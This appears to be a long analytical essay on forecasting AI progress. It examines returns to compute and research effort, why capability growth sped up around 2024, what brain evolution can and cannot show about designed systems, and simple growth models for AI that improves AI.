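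METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's records of its agents' performance on real research work. The length of task they completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. This is good reason to doubt that horizons on real work grow eightfold a year. But as iXBT notes, OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If staff hand over harder work each month, the records will understate the improvement.

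### Dividing the gains by the inputs

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A common estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about fifteenfold a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its main input because it combines better hardware and better algorithms in a single number.

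The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points while compute is multiplied by a constant factor, so it makes sense to ask how many points come with each tenfold increase. For 15 points a year and training compute alone, the answer is

$$\frac{15}{\log_{10} 5} = \frac{15}{0.70} \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

With effective compute, it is

$$\frac{15}{\log_{10} 15} = \frac{15}{1.18} \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

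Both figures describe logarithmic returns, so each additional unit of input adds fewer index points. Different estimates of input growth would change the number of points gained per tenfold increase in input, but they can't make the curve a straight line. Only a different scale or a different pattern of growth could make it straight.

The time horizon is different, because both the horizon and the inputs grow exponentially. If the horizon grows in proportion to $C^{\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute, then returns in minutes accelerate when $\gamma$ is above one and diminish when it is below one. For a horizon that grows eightfold a year,

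$$\gamma = \frac{\ln 8}{\ln 5} = 1.29 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln 8}{\ln 15} = 0.77$$

The first figure is for training compute and the second is for effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. So for these models, ten times the training compute has gone with a horizon about 20 times as long, which is an accelerating return. For the same models, ten times the effective compute has gone with a horizon about 6 times as long, which is a diminishing return.

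The result is just as sensitive to the other estimates. The table keeps training compute growing fivefold a year and varies the rest.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | ECI points per tenfold | $\gamma$, doubling in 7 months | $\gamma$, doubling in 4 months | $\gamma$, doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 5× | 21 | 0.74 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
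| 3× | 15× | 13 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| 6× | 30× | 10 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 60× | 300× | 6 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

With a four-month doubling time, returns measured in minutes are linear if algorithms improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, accelerating if they improve more slowly and diminishing if they improve faster. Few people think algorithms improve more slowly than that, so diminishing returns to effective compute are more likely than not. With the 89-day doubling time and algorithms improving by a factor of three a year, returns are almost exactly linear.

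The growth rate of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI has far less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones, and most record-setting models are closed. If their training compute had only doubled each year, effective compute would have grown sixfold a year and $\gamma$ would be 1.16, which again indicates accelerating returns.

Dividing gains by training compute alone also attributes programmers' improvements to compute. Somebody who bought ten times as many chips and changed nothing else should expect a smaller gain than this ratio suggests. Effective compute corrects for this in principle, but only if somebody can measure algorithmic progress separately.

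### Inferring better algorithms from better models

Researchers can't measure the quality of an algorithm directly. Instead, they compare how much compute two models needed to reach the same ability and attribute the difference to better algorithms, a category that in practice includes better data. The input on the horizontal axis is therefore calculated partly from the output on the vertical axis.

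Ho and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. They first looked within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes and one training method, to find how much ability rises with compute when the method is fixed. Call this slope $k$. They then looked at record-setting models over time and found that ability rose each year by some amount $\Delta b$ more than the extra compute could explain. An efficiency gain that has the same effect as this unexplained rise multiplies compute by

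$$e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6 \text{ times a year}$$

Suppose we now use this estimate to calculate returns to effective compute. If the logarithm of training compute grows by $g$ a year, ability rises by $kg + \Delta b$ and the logarithm of effective compute rises by $g + \Delta b/k$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{kg + \Delta b}{g + \Delta b/k} = k$$

The calculation always returns the slope it started with. If models improved twice as fast next year on the same compute, $\Delta b$ would go up and the ratio would still be $k$. So we can't use an estimate of algorithmic progress made this way to tell whether returns to effective compute are changing. The same problem arises if we measure selection pressure by the evolution it caused.

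The slope $k$ comes from models that differ mainly in size and compute, and equals about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. Combining $k$ with Ho and colleagues' formula for time horizons gives an exponent of 0.62, with a range from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three families. Because this exponent is below 1, returns seem to diminish when the method is fixed, even if we count the horizon in minutes. This is an extrapolation, since the formula comes from the models METR tested and most of the Llama models were much weaker.

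$k$ is also uncertain. Meta trained its Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times the compute. Epoch AI scores them at 98.4 and 113.6 on the ECI, a gap of 15 points. The gap was 19 points in the earlier edition of the index used in Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 speed-up. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters differ about fiftyfold in compute and by 13.6 points on the ECI, which is only 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

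These differences greatly affect the estimate for algorithms. Suppose there is a gain of 15 points a year while training compute grows fivefold annually. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 15 points, algorithms need to improve only about 2-fold a year to account for the rest of the gain. If it is worth 8 points, they need to improve 15-fold. Ho and colleagues therefore give a range from 1 to 50 times a year around their central estimate of 6.

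The threefold estimate comes from older work on the loss of language models. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This work uses a different measure of ability, so the division by effective compute isn't strictly circular. But reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages, so the threefold figure probably misses some recent progress.

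At the other extreme, the researcher Aaron Scher argued in 2025 that the figure might be as high as 60 times a year for developers catching up to an ability that another developer has already reached. These developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, which the company at the frontier cannot do, so their figure is likely to be too high for frontier models.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

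According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI models can complete, sped up by less, 40 per cent, from October 2024. The main possible causes are better returns to the same kind of training, more investment by developers, and a new training method with different returns.

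The first question is whether the acceleration was real. When Ho and colleagues tested their procedure for detecting accelerations on artificial data in which ability rose at a constant pace, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, in which eight curves had to predict data they had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures sped up. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted those three best. There was a sudden jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well.

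Progress showed no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. The faster pace may not extend to work that is harder to check.

The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is strong evidence of a new method. GPT-4.5, a conventional language model OpenAI released in February 2025, scores 137.6 on the ECI. GPT-5, a reasoning model released that August, scores 150. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, more compute can't explain the 12-point gain, and OpenAI must have moved to a better returns curve.

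Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and V3 at 133.1. For R1-Zero, a closely related model, the reinforcement learning took less than 4 per cent as much compute as the earlier training. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, 4 per cent more should add about 0.15 points, but R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3.

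R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so some of its gain came from using more compute on each question. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to remove that effect by testing models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Under those conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the horizon lengths aren't comparable. But METR's horizons have recently doubled every four months, so written reasoning probably accounts for a good part of that trend.

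Rising investment could still explain a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, even though total training compute had been growing at about the same rate for years. Reinforcement learning started from the low base that Ord noted, so developers could increase the compute they spent on it far faster than their total compute. A new method can therefore cause a jump when developers adopt it and then a steep slope while they raise spending on it. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, growth in the ECI should eventually slow, though it showed no clear sign of this by June 2026.

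Frontier AI companies' revenue was also growing faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue helps pay for chips and staff, though it isn't the same as research spending.

The remaining explanation, that ordinary training began to yield better returns, has little support. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If their training compute grew fivefold a year, they gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase, slightly less than the 9 points that Ho and colleagues' data give for a fixed method. Together, these figures would imply that algorithms did not improve at all over those two years. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong, but they provide no evidence that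 ordinary training was becoming more productive.

### Research effort as an input

A measure of what a whole company or industry gets for its effort should count research as an input alongside compute. Counting only compute treats reasoning models as a lucky improvement in performance for a given amount of compute, when companies had paid researchers to look for such improvements.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb developed a simple way to count it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define

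$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

One way to measure the effective number of researchers is to divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. If a technology keeps improving by the same percentage each year while the effective number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

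Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as many researchers by the end as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7 per cent a year. The researcher numbers supply the horizontal axis that Yudkowsky said was missing from graphs of Moore's law. For the US economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

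Whether the chip industry had diminishing returns still depends on the scale we use. Over the period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, or about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. Returns therefore accelerated steeply if we count transistors, but they diminished if we count doublings, because each doubling took more researchers than the one before. Bloom and his colleagues chose percentage growth because economists measure living standards that way. As with brain volume, it isn't obvious which scale is right for intelligence.

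The same method applies to AI software, with algorithmic efficiency in place of transistor numbers. If efficiency and research input both grow exponentially, the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of research is

$$r = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth of efficiency})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth of research input})}$$

For a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the result varies widely with the assumed growth of research.

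| Yearly growth of research input | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.7 |
| 3× | 1.0 |
| 5× | 0.7 |

The lowest row is plausible. AI research depends on computing power as well as staff, and Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If compute for experiments grows fivefold a year and matters more than the number of staff, each doubling of research input produces less than one doubling of efficiency. Returns look much better if the number of researchers matters most and grows more slowly.

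In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho applied this kind of model to several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, they estimated slightly less than one doubling of efficiency per doubling of research. Their estimates for some other programs were above one, but with wide margins of error. Chess programs have unusually good records of both effort and strength, while outsiders know neither very well for frontier language models.

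AI systems that help with research make research input even harder to measure. According to iXBT, agents' daily work for each OpenAI researcher has grown 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. But when OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team. That suggests the agents make a team about as productive as one 1.7 times its size (1 ÷ 0.6). Using these two figures for the growth in research input would give very different estimates of returns, and the survey is only a rough guide to which is closer to the truth.

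METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and interviews to examine the latest apparent acceleration. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

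That looks like a near doubling of returns when divided by training compute. But if METR is right about the cause, much of the apparent doubling comes from a rise in research input that doesn't appear in a count of chips or employees. Returns to research could have stayed the same or even fallen.

There is also some doubt about whether Anthropic's progress has lastingly sped up or jumped just once, when the company introduced Claude Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating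 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

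## What evolved brains can and cannot show about designed systems

Even a reliable returns curve for evolved brains would describe natural selection, but people design and train AI systems. Yudkowsky connected the two in 2013 by arguing that the engineers' "difficulty curve", his term for the effort needed to reach each level of ability, should be lower than natural selection's at every level.

His reason is that engineers can look ahead. Selection favours a change only if it helps straight away, so it rarely produces anything whose half-finished versions are useless. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, for example in ATP synthase, a molecule that makes fuel for cells. An engineer can picture the whole wheel, notice a fault and change the drawing. Selection is also slow. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every 2 per cent improvement to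 car engines since the Model T had taken a thousand generations to spread, and had only a 4 per cent chance of spreading at all. However, selection has a head start of several hundred million years.

### A lower curve can have a different shape

Yudkowsky concedes that one curve can lie below another without having the same shape. He imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. The table compares these times with those natural selection took, assuming about 600 million years from the first nervous systems to *H. erectus*.

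| | To *H. erectus* | From *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | 600 million years | 1.8 million years |
| Engineers in Yudkowsky's example | 80 years | 90 years |
| How many times faster the engineers are | 7.5 million | 20,000 |
| Engineers, if their curve had the same shape as selection's | 80 years | 3 months |

The engineers are far faster at both steps, so the example fits his premise. But the second step takes them 90 years instead of three months, which would give people far more time to prepare.

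Yudkowsky says he would be "astonished" if this happened. Nothing we have observed suggests that the two curves differ in this way, and a specific irregularity with no evidence for it deserves a low probability. Humans and chimpanzees also share nearly all their brain structures. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and thinks anyone who could make the cake should be able to add the icing.

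The first reason is weaker than it sounds. For the example to come true, the engineers' advantage must be 375 times smaller on the second step than on the first, and their advantages vary at least that much between other tasks. Machines could multiply large numbers faster than any person decades before they could reliably tell a cat from a dog. When Yudkowsky was writing, engineers had not built a machine that could fully copy itself, although cells have copied themselves for billions of years. He accepts that the relation between the curves is "bound to be irregular somewhere". It may be unlikely that an irregularity falls between *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens* in particular, but not astonishingly unlikely.

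The icing argument is better, but it assumes that AI passes through something like *H. erectus* on the way. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that if the 80- and 90-year figures proved right, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *H. erectus* without building anything like one, much as chess programs match grandmasters without thinking like them. This fairly describes language models, which learned to write essays and code without first acquiring an ape's perception, movement or social instincts.

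Language models learn from text written by people, which is a concrete reason to expect their gains to follow a different curve from those of evolved brains. Improvement may be easy while the models are learning answers people have already written down, and harder after that. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers partly avoids this, so the extra difficulty might appear mainly in work that is hard to check.

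Comparing the two curves also requires a common unit of effort. Calendar years are a poor unit because a year of selection on every living animal is very different from a year of laboratory work. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to express selection's effort as computation. They estimated that simulating all the nervous systems of the past billion years in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

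Much of that effort went into things unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences or mutations that were always lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers who avoided such waste might need 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or even 10²⁵ times less computation, and they see no good way to decide between these figures. That range is too wide for anyone to plot selection's curve and the engineers' curve on the same graph.

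### Whether evolution was lucky

Intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck. Even if it evolves on just one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It could undermine any argument that because blind evolution produced intelligence, producing it can't be that hard.

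How serious the problem is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose 10 people exist if a fair coin lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person has a numbered room, and yours is one of the first ten. If you reason as a random member of whichever population exists, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everybody in the small population has such a room but only 1 per cent of the large one does. If you also treat your own existence as evidence for the larger population, the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

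On the first way of reasoning, we can learn nothing about how difficult it was for intelligence to evolve from the fact that we did, so we need other evidence. The second strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers like us would then exist.

Other clever animals provide some evidence. People and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, which split from our line about 300 million years ago, can also make tools. People would still be here if octopuses and crows had stayed stupid, so the selection effect can't explain those animals' abilities. But all these animals inherited their nerve cells from the same worm-like ancestor, and evolving those cells may have been the lucky step. Shulman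 also lists the possibility that the hard step was the one from chimpanzee or crow to human.

The timing of human evolution counts against that possibility. Yudkowsky explains why with an example based on work by Robin Hanson. Many lock-pickers each have five hours to open five locks, one after another. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so hardly anyone finishes. Those who do finish spend hardly longer on a hundred-hour lock than on a ten-hour one, because anyone who got stuck on either ran out of time. We therefore can't tell from their times how hard each lock was, but the times at which they opened the locks are spread fairly evenly over the five hours.

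If $n$ very hard steps all happened to succeed within a time $T$, the chance that a particular one took less than $x$ is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{x}{T}\right)^n$$

If five hard steps took five billion years in total, the chance that a given step took less than 5 million years is 0.5 per cent, and the chance that it took less than 50 million years is about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to contain a hard step, and that a hard step is unlikely even in the 50 million years since our ancestors were about as clever as mice.

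The selection effect thus makes it hard to estimate how often planets produce intelligence, but it matters little for the few million years in Yudkowsky's claim. Ordinary good luck could still have played a part, since a change that would usually take 10 million years might have taken three.

### Reproductive success and usefulness

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the jump from chimpanzees to humans tells us little about AI, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or sharing knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for a very long time. The benefits of shared knowledge also go largely to the group, while selection acts mainly on individuals. Once these skills began to affect how many offspring people had, they could improve very fast. AI developers, by contrast, try to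 make every system useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve much more smoothly.

Yudkowsky is unpersuaded. He argues that, whatever selection favoured, a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape's brain were enough for everything from handaxes to nuclear power. So some designs gain a huge range of new abilities from a small addition, and AI developers might find one too. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution teaches us nothing, but it doesn't tell us how fast progress will be, because developers who reward usefulness throughout might get those abilities one at a time.

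In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. He gives a 50 per cent chance to the first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 per cent to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AIs.

Ngo's doubts about the first claim come partly from work on how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill passes through about $1/(1-p)$ learners before it is lost. That is 10 learners when $p$ is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 and 100 when it is 99. Gradual improvements in memory or attention can therefore make culture worth having rather suddenly, so the jump could have happened even if selection had favoured culture all along. Ngo gives a probability of about 40 per cent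 to the explanation that culture was not much use to less clever species, 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation that selection didn't directly favour it, and the remaining 15 per cent to the explanation that it was too complex for them to evolve.

On the second claim, Ngo points out that researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many lost interest in neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones. Researchers also understand trained networks poorly, and may train on whatever is easiest to measure, hoping that the skills carry over. They could then miss something important for much the same reason that selection did. A reader of Ngo's post replied that engineers want usefulness itself, so they are not short-sighted about culture in the way that selection is.

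Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a recent test of both views. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 ECI points higher than V3 for very little extra compute, so developers had evidently left a powerful improvement unused, as Ngo would expect. But at the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the gain equalled only five months of progress. That is much closer to Christiano's picture than to a repeat of human evolution, though one example can't rule out a larger oversight.

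### Culture and the loss of learning

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance more to knowledge built up over many generations than to individual cleverness. European explorers have starved in places where local people lived well, because they didn't know how to find or prepare the food. In experiments he discusses, children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. If he is right, human and chimpanzee brains differ much less than their achievements do.

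In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope builds on the same idea. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion times for each time selection acts. He calculates that even if culture preserved only 1/10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Once people could pass on what they had learned instead of losing it when they died, progress sped up enormously without any sudden improvement in brains.

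Pope thinks AI has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. Developers put most of their compute into training one large model, instead of starting millions of small ones and deleting them. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the old computation would help surprisingly little. If every model takes five times as much compute as the one before, all its predecessors together took only a quarter as much as it does:

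$$\tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{125} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

He still thinks very fast progress is possible if AIs start doing AI research or gathering their own training data. But he would judge that possibility on evidence from AI, because neither process happened to our ancestors.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputes the biology. Animals already pass on some of what they learn or build. Parents teach by example, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, and these neurons seem well suited to imitation. If animals could easily have gained by passing on more knowledge, it is odd that they had not already evolved to do so.

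Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas spread, vary and compete much as genes do. In his toy example, our ancestors could already pass on plenty of information but lacked one short, powerful piece. Finding it would have caused a jump even though they could pass on no more information than before. He also doubts that AI has little to gain from cultural evolution. A person who explains something new to a chatbot will usually have to explain it again in a new conversation.

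Research on chimpanzees supports part of Kulveit's criticism. Wild chimpanzees choose materials for termite-fishing tools by their mechanical properties, according to the University of Oxford's *Research into chimpanzee ‘engineers’ has implications for understanding human technological evolution*. Communities up to 5,000 kilometres apart use some of the same kinds of plant. They may have learned this from one another, but groups that far apart could also have discovered independently which stems bend well.

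Pope is therefore wrong if he means that every other species loses all its learning. The weaker claim, that other animals pass on very little general knowledge compared with people who have language, seems right. But it doesn't explain why language and culture took off when they did, or show whether something similar could happen to AI.

### Food, childbirth and wiring

The brain also had to evolve within the limits of a living body. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that the human brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. In newborns, the brain uses 65 per cent of that energy. A baby's head must also fit through the birth canal of a mother who walks upright.

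Communication is also slower in larger brains because signals have to travel further along axons, the fibres that connect neurons. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster, so doubling the speed takes about four times the energy.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but the thinnest axons are already near their limit. Heat makes the tiny valves that produce a neuron's signals open and close at random, and a very thin axon has too few valves for the errors to average out. The thinnest axons probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects brains to meet diminishing returns from such trade-offs rather than a hard limit.

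How fast returns diminish depends on the design. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that a primate brain with twice the mass has about twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent brain with twice the mass has only about 60 per cent more. Returns to brain mass, counted in neurons, are therefore roughly linear in primates and diminishing in rodents. A rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person. Since the returns curve differs even between groups of mammals, we have little reason to expect either group's curve to hold for computers.

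Herculano-Houzel also thinks that cooking, from about 1.5 million years ago, gave our ancestors enough energy for larger brains. Other great apes already spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. But archaeologists disagree about how early people controlled fire.

AI systems face some of these constraints and escape others.

| | Evolved brains | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the process rewards | surviving offspring | low loss, correct answers, usefulness to customers |
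| What the next version inherits | genes and whatever others teach | code, data, methods and sometimes weights |
| Energy | food, shared with the rest of the body | electricity, which developers can buy |
| Size | limited by the birth canal | limited mainly by cost |
| Speed | about 100 steps a second in a neuron | billions a second in a chip, with delays between chips |
| Redesign | small changes to a working animal | a fresh start is possible |

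Because of these differences, engineers could learn very little from a slowdown in brain growth, since difficulty getting food or giving birth could have caused it. They could learn more from steady improvement under constant selection, because brains would have kept improving despite constraints that engineers can mostly avoid, but nobody has shown that selection was constant.

### The enlarged brain and the enlarged transformer

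The closest parallel between brain evolution and language model development seems to be that enlarging an existing design brought new abilities. The human brain is broadly an enlarged primate brain, and developers have made language models much better by enlarging the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of them.

The parallel is much weaker for the size of the gains. A human brain has about 3.3 times the volume of a chimpanzee's. A transformer with 3.3 times as many parameters, trained on 3.3 times as much text, takes about 11 times the compute. In Ho and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in compute with a fixed training method adds 9 index points, so an 11-fold increase adds a little over 9 points, or about seven months of recent progress.

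No scale covers both apes and language models, but the difference between chimpanzees and people certainly looks like more than seven months of progress. Either enlarging a primate brain brings much better returns than enlarging a transformer, or much of the difference comes from culture and finer changes in wiring. In either case, we cannot use the growth of brains to predict how much a model will gain from being made larger.

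### When to use the analogy

Pope argues that we should ignore evolution when forecasting AI if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sudden rise and that mechanism is absent from AI development. He imagines a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but that is no evidence that other manufacturers' cars will.

The rule is sound, but Kulveit objects that we don't understand the mechanism well enough to apply it. If we don't know what made culture take off, we can't be confident that AI lacks it, but we also can't use it to predict a sudden jump in AI.

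A better test is to ask anyone who uses the analogy to name the mechanism, support it with evidence other than the outcome it is meant to explain, and show that it also operates in AI. The idea that an energy shortage can halt improvement while better designs are still available does fairly well, because we can measure how much energy brains and data centres use. The idea that childbirth limits intelligence fails because AI has no equivalent of childbirth.

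Yudkowsky's inference from steady brain growth to good returns in AI doesn't pass either. It needs evidence other than the growth itself of how strongly selection favoured intelligence, and a reason to think that training runs into the same difficulties in the same order.

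## When the improved system does the improving

Natural selection never got better at selecting as brains improved, but when AI does AI research, each improvement can speed up the search for the next. A returns curve measured under constant optimisation pressure then describes only part of the process, because it doesn't show how much more pressure a more able system can apply.

### From a returns curve to growth over time

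Yudkowsky explained the difference with bonds. An investor who sets the interest aside accumulates it at a steady rate, $y = mt$. An investor who uses it to buy more bonds has

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my$$

and their wealth grows exponentially. Applied to AI, this equation assumes that the speed of improvement is exactly proportional to ability. A more general version is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y^r$$

Doubling ability leaves the speed of improvement unchanged if $r = 0$, doubles it if $r = 1$ and quadruples it if $r = 2$. With $y = 1$ at the start and $m = 1$, the results are:

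| $r$ | $y$ at $t = 0.1$ | at $t = 0.5$ | at $t = 0.9$ | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | linear |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.6 | 2.1 | quadratic |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.6 | 2.5 | exponential |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.0 | 10 | infinite at $t = 1$ |

At $t = 0.1$ the four cases differ by only about 1 per cent, far less than the error in any measure of intelligence. So we can learn very little about $r$ from the early part of a feedback process.

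To connect $r$ with a returns curve, suppose that ability is a power of cumulative optimisation, $I = O^a$. Under constant pressure, returns accelerate if $a$ is above one and diminish if it is below one. Suppose also that a more able system applies more pressure, $P = I^b$. Because $P$ is the rate at which $O$ grows,

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = I^b = O^{ab}$$

This is the general equation again, with $r = ab$. If Yudkowsky is right that returns were linear or accelerating, and an AI's research output rises at least in proportion to its ability, then $ab$ is at least one and growth is exponential or faster. But the returns curve gives only $a$. Returns that diminish as a square root ($a = 0.5$) still lead to faster-than-exponential growth if $b = 3$, while accelerating returns with $a = 2$ lead to slower-than-exponential growth if $b = 0.25$.

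The product $ab$ also avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale. If we measure intelligence by the square of the old score, $a$ doubles and $b$ halves, so $ab$ stays the same.

### Between dying out and exploding

In the general equation, every value of $r$ between zero and one gives growth that continues forever without exploding. This middle range is wider than Yudkowsky suggested when he expected reinvestment either to die out or to explode, with little chance of anything in between.

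Edward Felten gave an example on the blog of Princeton's CITP in January 2018. Chess ratings had risen in a straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. He supposed that designing machines is like chess, so that the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \log I$$

Raising $I$ from 10 to 1,000 then only triples the speed of improvement, and intelligence at time $T$ grows roughly as $T \log T$, barely faster than a straight line. The 2013 "fizzle" forecast also used a logarithm, but it predicted a stall because it included only the latest gain rather than the system's accumulated work.

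In a comment under his 2008 post, Yudkowsky restated his claim by comparing the small range of speeds that people can comfortably follow to livable temperatures, which are rare in the universe. He concluded that an AI will probably be far too slow or far too fast for us. This would be a good argument if the speed were picked at random, but people do all the early work on an AI, as a reader pointed out, so its progress starts at a human pace.

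Suppose AI takes over software research when algorithms are becoming three times as efficient each year, and the supply of chips stays fixed. With $r = 0.5$, algorithms would be 14 times as efficient after five years and 42 times after ten, a pace people could follow. With $r = 1.5$ and the same starting speed, efficiency would become infinite in under two years. An explosion is still possible from this starting speed, but the speed makes an intermediate pace much less of a coincidence.

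Exponential growth can also be slow. The LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* describes a hypothetical AI that equals the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research, and that adds one more year's worth of research each year. Its software then improves by 1/80 a year, so it takes more than half a century to double. This calculation relies on measuring software in years of research, which makes past progress linear by definition. If we instead measure software by efficiency and take the common estimate of a threefold yearly gain, the doubling time is under eight months.

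### Adding up smaller and smaller gains

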